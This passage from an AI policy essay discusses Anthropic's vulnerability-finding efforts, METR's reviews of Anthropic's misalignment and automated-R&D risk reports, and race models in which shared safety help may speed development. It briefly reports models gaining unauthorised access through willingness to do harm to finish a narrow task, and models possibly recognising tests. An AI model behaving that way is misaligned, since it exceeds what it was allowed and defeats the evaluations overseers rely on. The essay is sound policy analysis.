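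The public record also leaves out much of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but points out that the record covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the repair does not appear there. The record seems incomplete even for open-source software, since VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed. Therefore, nobody outside the project can say how many flaws it has fixed in total.

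VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have found and repaired them first.

The quality of the reports is also in doubt. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 OSS Scanner reports they had published. They confirmed only six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. This is only one project, and people have already searched curl's code very thoroughly, so false alarms may be more common there than elsewhere.

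Having AI write the repairs as well would help, but those repairs can be faulty. When Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program worked. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are surely easier to repair.

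Finding and fixing flaws are separate steps, and the slower one limits how many flaws get fixed. If a group of maintainers can handle 100 reports a month, sending them 1,000 won't produce more than 100 repairs, and may produce fewer if they must first sort through false alarms. The help Anthropic offered with running its model had a face value 25 times that of its donations. Paying for more of maintainers' time might have achieved more, at least for open-source software.

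### Whether the leaders have anything like a vaccine

Donors to the smallpox campaign had a vaccine that worked in every country. Leading AI developers can share useful precautions, such as filtering out misuse and isolating models during tests, but they have no proven way to control a very capable AI system.

Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about models up to July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the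 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything. Some examples that were in the internal version but not the public one made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

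The review weakens the case for sharing the leading developers' safety methods with those behind them. If current models are safe because they are not yet capable of serious harm, their record doesn't show whether the methods work. A lagging developer could copy everything Anthropic does and still have no assurance that its next, more capable model would be safe.

Even Anthropic, the developer with the best grades in the AI Safety Index, has not solved these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. The company blamed this summer's unauthorised access partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

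METR's other reviews are mixed. In May, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

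Even the evidence about these risks can be hard to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the removal also prevents lagging developers from learning from the evidence.

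There is still a lot worth sharing. Many careless developers don't test for dangerous abilities at all, and they could start with imperfect methods. Helping them do so would prevent many ordinary mistakes, but it is unlikely to eliminate the problem.

### When safer methods lead to faster development

Even a proven method might not reduce the risk if developers used it to go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models an international race for a risky technology in which competitors can go faster by neglecting safety, but an accident would harm everyone. Related work by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues on the safety-performance trade-off examines what happens when new knowledge makes safety cheaper. A developer may keep the extra safety or use the savings to improve its model's performance.

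A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose a developer's risk of causing a disaster is

risk = speed / safety skill

If a developer has a speed of 10 and a skill of 100, the risk is 10/100, or 10%. If a donor doubles the developer's skill to 200 and its speed stays at 10, the risk falls to 5%. If the developer also doubles its speed to 20, the risk returns to 10%. At any higher speed, the risk is greater than it was before the donor helped.

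How much a developer speeds up depends on how much it values extra speed. Doubling its skill halves the risk that each extra unit of speed adds, so a developer that weighs that risk against the value of speed will speed up until a further unit is worth half as much to it as before. The table shows three possibilities.

| Value of a further unit after speed doubles | New speed | New risk |
|---|---|---|
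| 25% of its earlier value | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| 50% of its earlier value | 20 | 10% |
| 71% of its earlier value | 40 | 20% |

In the first row, extra speed soon loses its value, so the developer keeps part of the safety gain. In the last row, extra speed stays valuable, perhaps because the race is close and a small lead could decide it. The developer then goes four times as fast and doubles the risk.

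A rival's response can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a leader and a laggard both have a speed of 10, but the leader has a skill of 200 and the laggard 100. Their risks are 5% and 10%, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 14.5%. The leader then doubles the laggard's skill. The laggard speeds up to 15, so its own risk falls only to 7.5%. If the leader feels threatened and speeds up to 16, its risk rises to 8%, and the chance of at least one disaster rises slightly to 14.9%.

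Sharing safety knowledge should lower the risk when something other than fear of an accident limits the recipient's speed, such as a shortage of chips, or when one competitor is so far ahead that going faster would not change who wins. It is more likely to raise the risk when the race is close and fear of an accident was the main thing holding the recipient back. A rule that limits the risk to 10% would not solve this, because a developer with twice the safety skill could double its speed and still comply, so the limit would have to tighten as safety skill improved.

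The most careless developers may be the least likely to offset safety help by speeding up. A developer that doesn't worry about accidents is already going as fast as it can, so making accidents less likely wouldn't make it go faster. If it used a better method, its risk would fall by the full amount. But it would be hard to persuade it to use one, especially if the method slows it down.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. This fits the worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some developers will gamble because ignoring safety is faster. But participants in a simplified game don't face regulators, shareholders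 or a real disaster, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for an AI company.

If falling behind makes developers careless, helping a laggard catch up might make it more careful. But it could also make the leader more careless, or turn another developer into the new laggard. A donor therefore has to consider how its help would affect every developer in the race.

### Paying for caution and sharing the winnings

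A donor could instead change what developers gain by going faster. Suppose two equally good developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 80%. Each developer that cuts corners also adds an independent 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows a developer's average payoff if the winner keeps everything and if the winner gives 40% to the loser.

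| Developer's choice | Winner keeps all, rival careful | Winner keeps all, rival cuts corners | Winner shares, rival careful | Winner shares, rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | 16 | 50 | 35.2 |
| Cut corners | 64 | 32 | 44.8 | 32 |

When the winner keeps everything, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both cut corners, and each gets 32 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. When the winner shares, each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, because the loser now has something to lose from a disaster and the extra chance of winning from cutting corners is worth less.

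A government could get the same result by paying each developer a little more than 16 to be careful. Sharing the prize needs no outside money, but the loser has to believe that the winner will pay. A company might sign a binding contract, but it is harder to see who would enforce one between the United States and China, particularly if the prize included military power. Either way, someone would have to check that the developers were being careful.

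Research on subsidies gives further reasons to be selective. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes earlier work by Han and colleagues on taxing unsafe development and subsidizing safe development. They found that both policies can reduce risk in some conditions, but that only taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. Their work left out international competition.

In the paper's model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising the more productive developer often improves overall safety more than giving the same subsidy to a less productive one. Helping a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals also tends to work, but helping one that is only somewhat more concerned often backfires. These results run against the usual advice for a weakest-link good. But developers can also spend these subsidies on performance,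 so the results are a stronger warning against giving chips or money than against giving misuse filters.

The leader could also offer the laggard some of its technology in return for leaving the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports that Stafford and Trager, who took the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model, found that a leader may gain from such a deal. Capability spillover would then be part of what the leader offers. The deal works only if the two are not too close in capability, because a laggard with a good chance of winning would demand too much. The leader would also need a reliable way to confirm that the laggard had stopped, since the shared technology would make it easier for the laggard to start again.
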